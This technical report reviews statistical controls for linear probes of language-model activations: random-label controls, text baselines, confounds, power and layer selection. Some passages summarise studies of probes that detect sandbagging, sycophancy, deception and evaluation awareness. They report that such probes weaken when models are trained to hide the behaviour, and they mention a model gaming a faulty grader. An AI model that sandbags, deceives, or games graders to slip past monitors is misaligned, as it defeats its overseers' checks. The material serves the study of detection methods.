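| Random labels | The probe can fit almost any labels | Confounds in the data |
| Text baseline | Simple features of the wording are enough | Features the baseline is too weak to use |
| Splitting by question | The probe recognizes questions from its training data | Cues that many questions share, such as difficulty |
| Regressing out known features | Those features explain the score | Features that nobody measured |
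| Balanced labels | The balanced features explain the score | Combinations of those features |

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds information in the activations or learns the task itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. A word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

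| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was almost as accurate with meaningless tags as with real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there, which helps in guessing their parts of speech.

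*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations contain the identity of each word, so a probe's success on the control task comes partly from the activations. The paper's own probe, which prompts the model, looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by another test.

Truth probes need a different control because each statement usually occurs only once, so no repeated word can carry a random label from the training data to the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning traces. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a trace will succeed. Activations from early in the trace succeed more often, so the control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROCs were 0.28 higher than the control probes' in Llama 3.1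 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

An ordinary label shuffle doesn't test for confounds, because it breaks the labels' link to length and format as well as to the property. A probe that detects only length will still easily beat the shuffled control.

### Comparing the probe with the text

A text baseline is better at exposing confounds in the wording. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Guessing gives 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%, but TF-IDF, the word-count baseline, reached 54.6%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only to the extent that it beats the best baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. By that rule, only the emotion probe's 9-point lead over TF-IDF counts as evidence.

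How much a probe outperforms a text baseline depends on the property. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for TF-IDF, which misses the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries written with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for the stronger text baselines.

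Even when a probe beats a word-count classifier by a large margin, a careful reader might still be able to detect the property from the text. The model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. The probe may do better than word counts only because the activations reflect word order and context.

Another way to test whether a probe depends on the text is to remove the parts that reveal the property. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this with probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the evidence, including system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

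The researchers also trained models to show the behaviors without mentioning them. The probes' AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51 on these models, and for bias it fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Unlike the filtering test, this comparison changes the model as well as the text, so retraining may have caused part of the drop by altering the activations.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. The probes depended on those words, but an AUROC that far below 0.5 means they ranked the two groups mostly in reverse, so the activations still separated the groups.

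When the evidence is in the text, reading the output may work as well as probing, as it did for the looped model discussed earlier. The same can happen when a model learns to cheat by copying a wrong number from the prompt that a faulty grader accepts. A probe might detect the copying almost perfectly, but so would a one-line program that compares the answer with the prompt.

### Three kinds of reasoning, perfectly separated

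Confounds are especially hard to avoid when each class comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built such a case on purpose. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 250 tasks for each of three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deductive:** logic questions with four options, from LogiQA 2.0.
- **Inductive:** science questions with four options, from ARC-Challenge.
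- **Abductive:** choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, from αNLI.

Logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt classified tasks as deductive, inductive or abductive with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32 of 40. However, every deductive task came from LogiQA, every inductive task from ARC and every abductive task from αNLI, so a second probe trained to identify the dataset had the same labels and necessarily also reached 100%. The first probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning. A random-label control would not have revealed the problem, because a probe trained on shuffled labels would score about 33%, making the 100% look even better.

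Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

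That conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset determines the label. Removing everything that predicts the dataset also removes everything that predicts the kind of reasoning, whether or not the model represents it. The six-point example from the start of this report shows what happens. There, truth really did move the activations, giving the true statements an average of (2, 0) and the false ones an average of (−2, 0). Subtracting each class's average gives:

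| True statements | False statements |
|---|---|
| A: (−3, −3) | D: (−3, −3) |
| B: (0, 0) | E: (0, 0) |
| C: (3, 3) | F: (3, 3) |

Every true statement now coincides with a false one, so no classifier of any kind can separate them. With real activations the points would not coincide, but the class averages would still be equal, so logistic regression would still fail. When all weights are zero, the slope of its loss is proportional to the differences between the class averages. If the averages are equal, the slope is zero, and because the problem is convex, zero weights are the best solution. The probe then gives every example the same score. (The ridge penalty makes the removal very slightly incomplete.) *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, presents a method that does this deliberately. It provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept while changing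 the activations as little as possible.

So the experiment was guaranteed to produce chance accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dataset may remove real signal, and they leave a milder test, removing only option count and response length, to future work. That test probably wouldn't show whether the probe detects the kind of reasoning either. When they kept only the two datasets with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, but it could have used vocabulary and subject matter as easily as the kind of reasoning.

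One of their other figures looks wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3%. It should reach about 67%. All 250 tasks with two options are abductive, so it can get all of those right. The 500 tasks with four options are half deductive and half inductive, so choosing either kind gets another 250 right:

(250 + 250) / 750 = 0.667.

A classifier that gives the same answer every time would get 33.3% accuracy here, so the analysis may have recorded the same number of options for every task. Such an error wouldn't change the main result, because the dataset determines the number of options and the regression already removed the effect of the dataset.

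Sahoo and colleagues ran two further experiments to show that Qwen3-14B reasons in the same way on all three datasets. In one, they compared each written response with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They call this near random, but with several hundred responses the standard error is only about two percentage points, so 42.5% is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance. This result doesn't show that the model reasons differently on the three datasets either, because the responses also differ in topic.

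The other experiment steered the model on at most 15 tasks it had got wrong. Steering from one kind of reasoning toward another corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The difference is little more than one task, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect.

### A design that could separate reasoning from format

A better experiment would cross the two factors, so that every source contains every kind of reasoning. Researchers could write a deductive, an inductive and an abductive question about each of several short stories, keeping the number of options the same and the length and vocabulary similar. They could do the same with science passages and legal cases.

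To see why this helps, suppose that source and kind of reasoning each shift the activation by a fixed amount:

h = m + s(source) + r(kind) + e,

where m is the overall average and e is everything else. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, the average for LogiQA is m + s(LogiQA) + r(deductive), and subtracting it removes both shifts. In a crossed design with equal numbers of each kind, the average for a source is m + s(source) + r̄, where r̄ is the average of the three reasoning shifts. Subtracting it leaves r(kind) − r̄ + e, so the difference between kinds survives. A probe trained on stories and science passages and tested on legal cases could then succeed only through something the sources share, and a text baseline would show whether that was just wording. If the probe failed even on new questions from the sources it was trained on, the null result would be informative, since the design would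 not have forced it.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this design in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They divided correct solutions to math and theorem problems into short spans and had GPT-5 label each span with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion or doing arithmetic. A single solution contains several operations, so the dataset a span comes from doesn't determine its label. In a check on 84 spans, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76%.

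| Model | Position in the trace only | Words only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

These are AUROCs for telling one operation from the other seven, averaged over operations. On spans containing words typical of a different operation, the Qwen3-8B probe still reached 0.919. The activations therefore contain information about the operation that word counts miss. Some of it may come from earlier in the trace, which affects the activations but isn't part of the span. GPT-5 labeled the operations from the text, so a reader can identify them too. The study is evidence that the model represents what each step is doing, but it doesn't show whether deductive and inductive problems put the model into different modes.

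### Reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a similar claim about reasoning and memory. They compute a difference-of-means direction between questions that require reasoning and those that require recall, at the last token before the answer. They call this direction a linear reasoning feature, or LiReF, and find it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families.

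Part of their data has the same weakness as Sahoo and colleagues' data. All the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and its multilingual version count as reasoning, and all the factual questions in PopQA and the humanities sections of a Chinese exam count as recall. Any feature that distinguishes math from trivia could therefore separate the two groups.

The MMLU-Pro exam questions are a better test because both classes come from one benchmark. GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). The rank correlation between this score and the position of a question's activation along the direction was 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. The same direction also separated questions across languages and answer formats, so language and format are unlikely confounds. But reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro probably contain more numbers and formulas and come more often from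 subjects such as physics. The paper's main text has no text baseline to show how well such features alone would predict the score. A stronger test would use recall questions full of numbers and reasoning questions without any.

Steering gives some independent evidence that the probe reads the property. Hong and colleagues tuned the steering strength on separate data, then moved activations toward reasoning on reasoning questions and toward recall on recall questions. Accuracy rose on most benchmarks. For LLaMA3-8B, it rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA. A confound such as topic wouldn't obviously produce these gains, but the main results include no comparison with random directions.

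The lack of that comparison matters most for a smaller experiment on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But because the questions were chosen for the model's failures, accuracy could only rise, and almost any disturbance will correct some answers. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and gave it a better chance of guessing right, steering in random directions corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers.

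### Labels that answer cues cannot predict

Instead of removing confounds afterwards, researchers can choose labels that the confounds don't predict. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, did this for answer correctness. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe's task is to tell whether the appended word fits:

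| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Suppose 40 of 50 right answers and 10 of 50 wrong answers are short. With ordinary labels, a probe that calls short answers right and long answers wrong is 80% accurate. With the new labels, every answer appears once with label 1 and once with label 0, so a probe that uses only length is exactly 50% accurate. A probe that uses only the answer's style, the question's difficulty or the appended word is also 50% accurate.

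The protection is stronger for a linear probe. Let c be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is 1 when c × t = 1. If the activation contained c and t only as separate directions, the probe's score would be a·c + b·t for some weights a and b. The two rows with label 1 would score a + b and −(a + b), and the two with label 0 would score a − b and −(a − b). The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any weights. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the answer with the appended word, for example by computing whether they fit together, so a low linear score wouldn't show that the model lacks information about correctness.

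A non-linear probe can combine features itself. In the example, a small neural network can learn the rule "short and True, or long and False", which is 80% accurate. Answer cues could therefore still help such a probe, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained all probes on TriviaQA, keeping all answers to a question in the same split. The linear probe in this table is the covariance-corrected difference of means described earlier. The last column is for a neural network trained on plain right-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer, with no word appended.

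| Model | Test questions | Linear, new labels | Network, new labels | Network, plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.703 | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.643 | 0.678 | 0.607 |

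The linear scores are modest, but they are the most convincing evidence here. They are well above 0.5 in all three models, on both the training dataset and a new one, and neither answer length nor question difficulty alone can produce them. The model's own computation could still link either cue to the word "True", but then the cue would be part of how the model judges the answer.

Bhandari and colleagues think the networks score higher because a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. They may be right, but the extra 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA could also come from the networks combining answer cues with the appended word. More training data and a better covariance estimate did not close the gap.

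In Gemma and Llama, the plain-label probes scored higher than the other kind on TriviaQA and lower on HaluEval. We would expect this if the plain-label probes relied partly on cues specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also use activations at different tokens, and the study doesn't separate the effect of token position from that of the labels.

### What output confidence leaves unexplained

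A probe for errors may only detect that the model is unsure, which can be read from its next-token probabilities without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of the probe's signal remains after accounting for this uncertainty. The probe predicts the loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This loss does not measure whether reasoning is correct.

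Carmichael first predicted the loss on each token from the model's confidence (its highest next-token probability) and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael then labeled each token 1 if the actual loss was higher than predicted and 0 otherwise, so the probe had to detect when the model did worse than expected given its confidence. The probe was evaluated by the rank correlation between its score and the loss, after removing what confidence and vector length explain in both.

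In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with these controls, and to 0.211 with a further control for how spread out the next-token probabilities were. Across 14 models, the controls for confidence and vector length removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation (range 44% to 76%). Much of what a raw probe of this kind detects is therefore already available from the output.

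Regressing out confidence works here because confidence doesn't determine the label. Two tokens can have the same confidence and very different losses, so some signal can remain. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, however, two tasks from the same dataset always had the same label, so regressing out the dataset would also remove the signal for the label.

The remaining signal varied widely between models. It was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, where a non-linear probe did hardly better (0.102). In Pythia, a family of models trained on similar data, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended near 0.10, while six other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three had reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of the signal even as its predictions improved. The title's claim about architecture is too strong, because training matters too. Mistral 7B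 and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, but scored 0.313 and 0.093.

### Decodable but not prominent

Even when a probe has passed every control for confounds, the property may account for little of what the activations contain. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of a random network's input if the network has enough outputs. In a simulation, they passed points in a square through an untrained network with random weights. A linear probe could recover each point's coordinates nearly perfectly once the network had about 100 outputs.

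A suggested further check is to predict the activations from the property. One test used a network with 1,024 outputs, trained to make coordinates (the property here) easy to recover. The coordinates explained 99% of the variation in its activations when the training included a strong penalty on large weights, and 78% when it didn't. In a random network, they explained about 20%. Six vision models trained on real images fell between a random network and one organized mainly around the tested properties.

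A small but reliable signal is enough for a detector to catch errors, but the claim that a model organizes its activations around truth is justified only if truth is prominent in them. Marks and Tegmark's plots of true and false statements are evidence of that prominence, but only for their deliberately uniform datasets.

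## How much evidence is there in a score near chance?

A score near chance is good evidence against a signal only if the experiment would probably have found one. Many probing experiments are too small for that. With 100 test examples, a probe whose true accuracy is 55% looks like guessing about five times out of six. Labeling errors and small training sets can hide much stronger signals. On some data, even an arbitrary direction scores far from 0.5.

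### Error bars and power

Accuracy measured on n independent test examples has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the probe's true accuracy. For a guessing probe and 100 examples, this is 0.05. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so guessing can easily give anything from 40% to 60%. The corresponding formula for AUROC, when n₁ positives and n₀ negatives don't differ, is

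SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)).

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard error is 0.058, so AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.61 are compatible with chance. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the range widens to 0.31–0.69 because the rarer class limits the precision.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the number of test examples has to be about

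n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

| True accuracy of the probe | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

These counts assume the examples are independent. Ten reasoning traces on one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than ten traces on different questions. If each question has m traces and the probe's results on them have correlation ρ, the variance of the probe's score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 780 traces with ten per question and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the test is as precise as one with about 140 independent traces. Resampling whole questions instead of single traces gives error bars that account for this correlation.

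### Turning a null into an upper bound

A non-significant result doesn't establish that there is no effect. An equivalence test addresses that claim directly. The researcher picks a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and tests whether the effect is smaller than that in both directions. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

A probe that gets 50 of 100 test examples right has a 90% interval for its true accuracy of 42% to 58%. That rules out a true accuracy of 60% but not one of 55%. Showing with 80% power that a probe is within 5 points of chance takes about 860 test examples, even if its true accuracy is exactly 50%.

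The margin needs a justification. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its advantage over probes trained on shuffled labels is statistically significant and at least 5 points. The 5-point threshold comes from probes placed before the part of the sentence that determines whether it is grammatical. Those probes differed from the shuffled-label probes by −2.6 to +1.7 points, which suggests how large a meaningless difference can be.

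Such an upper bound applies to one fitted probe at one place in the model. A non-linear probe, or a probe at another token, might still succeed.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose a probe is right with probability a, and a random fraction e of the test labels are wrong. The measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a probe that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The first term counts right predictions that match right labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that match wrong labels. When a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the probe's lead over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Here it falls from 30 points to 12, and the number of test examples needed to detect it rises from about 20 to about 135. If the classes are the same size, AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor.

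Label errors also raise the upper bound on a probe's true accuracy. The null result above had an upper limit of 58%. If 30% of the labels were wrong, that limit would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.5 + 0.08/0.4, or 70%, so a score near chance would be compatible with quite a good probe.

Nobody knows the error rate e for ratings of reasoning, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. Two raters who each make independent errors at rate e on a yes-no question agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). If they agree on 70% of reasoning steps, e is about 0.18. Even a perfect probe would then match either rater only 82% of the time, and a probe that is right 80% of the time would match 69% of the time.

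This estimate is too optimistic if the raters share a bias. Two language models that both mark down untidy layouts will agree often and still be wrong about the reasoning. Such errors can also raise a probe's score, because layout is easy to detect and the probe can learn to predict the raters' bias from it. The formula covers only random errors in the test labels, but errors in the training labels also make the fitted direction worse.

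### Too few training examples

A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per entry plus a constant. Fitting n labels exactly means solving n equations, one per example. If n is at most 4,097, a solution exists for any labels unless the activations are duplicates or otherwise dependent. Even with 8,194 examples, a linear probe can separate the two classes under half of all possible labelings. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the activations reflect the property.

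The same freedom can make a probe fail on new data even if a good direction exists, because the fitted weights reflect accidents of the training sample. An idealized case shows how bad this can get. Suppose there are two equally large classes, the noise has the same size in each of d directions, and the class averages lie 2m noise standard deviations apart. The best possible direction has accuracy Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference-of-means probe fitted on n examples has an accuracy of about

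Φ( m² / √(m² + d/n) ).

For m = 0.84, the best direction is 80% accurate. With d = 4,096, the fitted probe does much worse:

| Training examples | Expected accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 79% |

A researcher with 100 training examples would need about 1,000 test examples to distinguish this probe from guessing. The numbers will differ for real activations because they vary far more in some directions than in others.

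A learning curve can help show whether a probe scored near chance because it had too little training data. The researcher refits the probe on growing shares of the training data and plots the held-out score. If the curve is still rising at the end, more data would probably help. A flat curve is better evidence that there is nothing to find, but it has to cover a wide range of training set sizes. For example, if going from 50 to 100 training examples raises accuracy from 53% to 54%, the curve would look flat even though accuracy might keep rising with more data.

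Another check is to vary the penalty on large weights, since a heavier penalty makes the probe less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. If the held-out score rises as the penalty grows, the original null result was at least partly due to overfitting. The researcher has to choose the final penalty using only the training data, because picking the one with the best held-out score would inflate that score.

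### The best of 32 layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness signals in diffusion language models, states that it chose the best layer using the same scores it reports. Choosing a layer this way can make a true null look like a positive result. If 32 independent layers all contain no signal and the test set has 100 examples, the best layer's accuracy will average about 60%, and the probability that at least one layer passes a one-sided 5% test is 81%.

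Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is usually smaller. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined published probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use. For the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, he estimated that choosing the best layer was equivalent to choosing the best of 4 to 45 independent tries. At the median, this selection alone could account for about 30% of the reported distance from 0.5.

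The location of the best layer is even less certain than its score. When Noël resampled the test items for a second set of published probes, the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the network, and as much as 83%.

One remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Another is a permutation test that repeats the whole procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probes at every layer, records the best score, and does this K times. The p-value is

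p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1).

In a permutation test, the best layer is chosen again for each shuffle of the labels, as it was for the real labels, so the comparison needs no further correction for choosing among layers. The shuffling has to preserve how labels are grouped by question. If all examples from a question share a label, they should keep a shared label when labels are shuffled between questions. If a question has both right and wrong attempts, labels should be shuffled only among the attempts at that question.

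When many layers are tested separately, 100 shuffles are too few, because the p-values must be corrected for the number of tests. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested 21 layers with Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/21, or 0.0024. With 100 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/101, or 0.0099, so no result could have been significant, however strong the signal. The test needed at least 419 shuffles. This minimum can also give effects of different sizes the same p-value. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares its probes with 100 random draws and reports p = 0.010, the lowest value possible, in eight comparisons with quite different effect sizes.

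### When chance is not 0.5

The best-known example of a misleading 50% baseline concerns Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 for finding a truth direction without labels. It takes a question with the answer "yes" and the same question with the answer "no", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, minimize

min(p⁺, p⁻)² + (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)².

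The loss has one term that rewards a confident choice between the answers and another that requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The loss is the same for a probe that gets everything right and one that gets everything wrong, so the method allows the researcher to reverse all predictions if accuracy is below 50%. This reversal alone raises the expected accuracy of a probe that guesses at random to 54% on 100 examples.

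In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the accuracy of randomly initialized, untrained CCS probes. They averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, so a trained probe with 75% accuracy on that data would be no better than the average untrained one. Trained CCS probes did better, and one CCS author replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. He took the random probes' success as evidence that the truth direction is prominent, and doubted that most models and datasets would behave this way. Roger had included only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

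Roger also found that CCS doesn't identify a unique direction. He ran it 20 times, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Removing the difference of means instead lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Someone who removed only the CCS direction and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth. The probes' loss on CCS's own objective was also sometimes above 0.2 on new data, and a probe can get 0.2 by answering 0.4 every time.

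Why would an arbitrary direction separate two classes at all? Noël gives an approximate answer. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and tr(Σ) the total variance of the activations within a class. For a random direction,

d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ), and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where d′ is Cohen's d for the two classes along that direction. If the classes differed along just one of thousands of equally noisy directions, d′ would be close to zero. In the models Noël tested, the ratio was 100 to 1,000 times larger than that. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer, and he measured 0.60. Taking the best layer raises it further. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC that Manek had published in 2026 was 0.69, while directions built from scrambled labels averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format.

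Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, found even higher baselines. Two models judged whether their own responses were deceptive, and a linear probe on the activation just before the verdict predicted the label a separate monitor had assigned. The researchers then applied the same probe direction to activations from when the models wrote the responses, and compared both results with 100 random directions.

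Random directions varied just as widely in Yen's experiment. Yen altered a year in each of a set of biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62, and Yen tested whether a probe could separate the two groups. The probe was trained on a different dataset, in which a passage contradicts what the model has learned. With so few claims, sampling error alone could produce AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.59, but at the last layer random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

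Other studies report both very high and very low baselines. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for deception using directions that contrast groups of personas, and compares these with directions that contrast random groups. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models.

| Test | Probe's AUROC | Arbitrary directions |
|---|---|---|
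| Asad and colleagues, judging a response | 0.92–0.96 | 95th percentile 0.75–0.87 |
| Asad and colleagues, writing a response | 0.66–0.69 | 95th percentile 0.73 and 0.82 |
| Yen, last layer | 0.98 | 97.5th percentile 0.91 |
| Yen, layer 22 | 0.53 | 97.5th percentile 0.92 |
| *The Geometry of Lies*, one of six tests | 0.91 | 97.5th percentile 0.94 |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | at least 0.7 | about 0.5 |

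After Holm's correction, only the last layer in Yen's experiment beat random directions. When Yen drew the random directions to match how the claims' activations vary, no layer did.

Asad and colleagues found a 95th-percentile baseline of only 0.53 to 0.54 with shuffled labels, much lower than with random directions. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to confounds as well as to the property. Random directions are scored against the real labels, so they can do well by picking up a real difference between the classes, perhaps one as simple as length.

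So the activations may contain information about the label even when a probe fails to beat random directions. The scores of 0.66 to 0.69 during writing are an example. For one model, they come from 863 pairs of a deceptive and an honest response, which would put 0.66 about nine standard errors above 0.5 if the pairs were independent. The activations probably do differ between the two kinds of response, but the experiment didn't show that the direction for recognizing deception has anything to do with the difference. Asad and colleagues note that a few components dominate these averaged activations, and that the largest one tracks the length of the response.

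The baseline can be high for other reasons too. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) predicts which of an agent's actions depend on earlier ones. Predictions from five numbers describing the actions' positions reached an AUROC of 0.79, and a probe on a model with random weights reached 0.76, so an AUROC of 0.75 would be a null result on that task.

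The highest achievable score matters as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reporting how far a probe gets from a floor, the score that simple inputs allow, to a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and probed for the logarithm of the studies' total weight. On a different kind of data, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less information about the total weight, which lowered the ceiling on the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still covered about 80% of the distance to the ceiling, so its lower score did not show that the model's representation had broken down. If the ceiling is close to the floor, every probe will give a null result.

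### Scores far below chance

When the training and test examples come from the same dataset, an AUROC of 0.2 on held-out data often results from how the researcher split the dataset, even though it looks like a strong signal with the sign reversed.

The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example with a probe fitted on all the others. Take 50 true and 50 false statements whose activations carry no information about truth. When a true statement is held out, 49 true and 50 false ones remain, so a heavily penalized probe predicts the more common class and wrongly labels the statement "false". When a false statement is held out, the probe wrongly labels it "true". Accuracy is therefore 0%. AUROC is also 0, because every true statement gets a slightly lower score than every false one.

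Random splits can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a balanced dataset has five true and five false statements about Peru. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, a probe can learn that statements about Peru tend to be true, but the two left for testing are both false.

Near-copies with opposite labels make it much worse. Yen's training data came in pairs, one version of a question with a contradictory passage and one without. Splitting the rows at random put many pairs on both sides, so the closest training example to a test example often had the opposite label. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 24%. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%. Leakage between training and test data usually inflates a score, but here it pushed the score below chance. A permutation test that swaps labels within pairs and keeps the faulty split would expose the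 problem, because the shuffled scores would also fall well below 50%. (Reversals on an entirely different dataset have other causes.)

### A small null from start to finish

*Coherence vs Relevance Geometry*, a post that LessWrong's automated filter rejected, reports a null result on Pythia-160m, a small model whose activations have 768 entries. Each prompt paired a problem with a correct description, an irrelevant description taken from a different problem, or random tokens. Logistic regression separated correct descriptions from random tokens almost perfectly at every layer. When it had to separate correct from irrelevant descriptions, its AUROC fell from 0.23 at the first layer to 0.07 at the last. The post concludes that the model has no linear feature for relevance.

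The test used 126 examples in five-fold cross-validation. If half were relevant, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.05, so the last layer's score is more than eight standard errors below chance. If the examples carried no information and the split was sound, a score that low would almost never occur. These scores therefore need a separate explanation, though the post treats them as a failure to beat chance.

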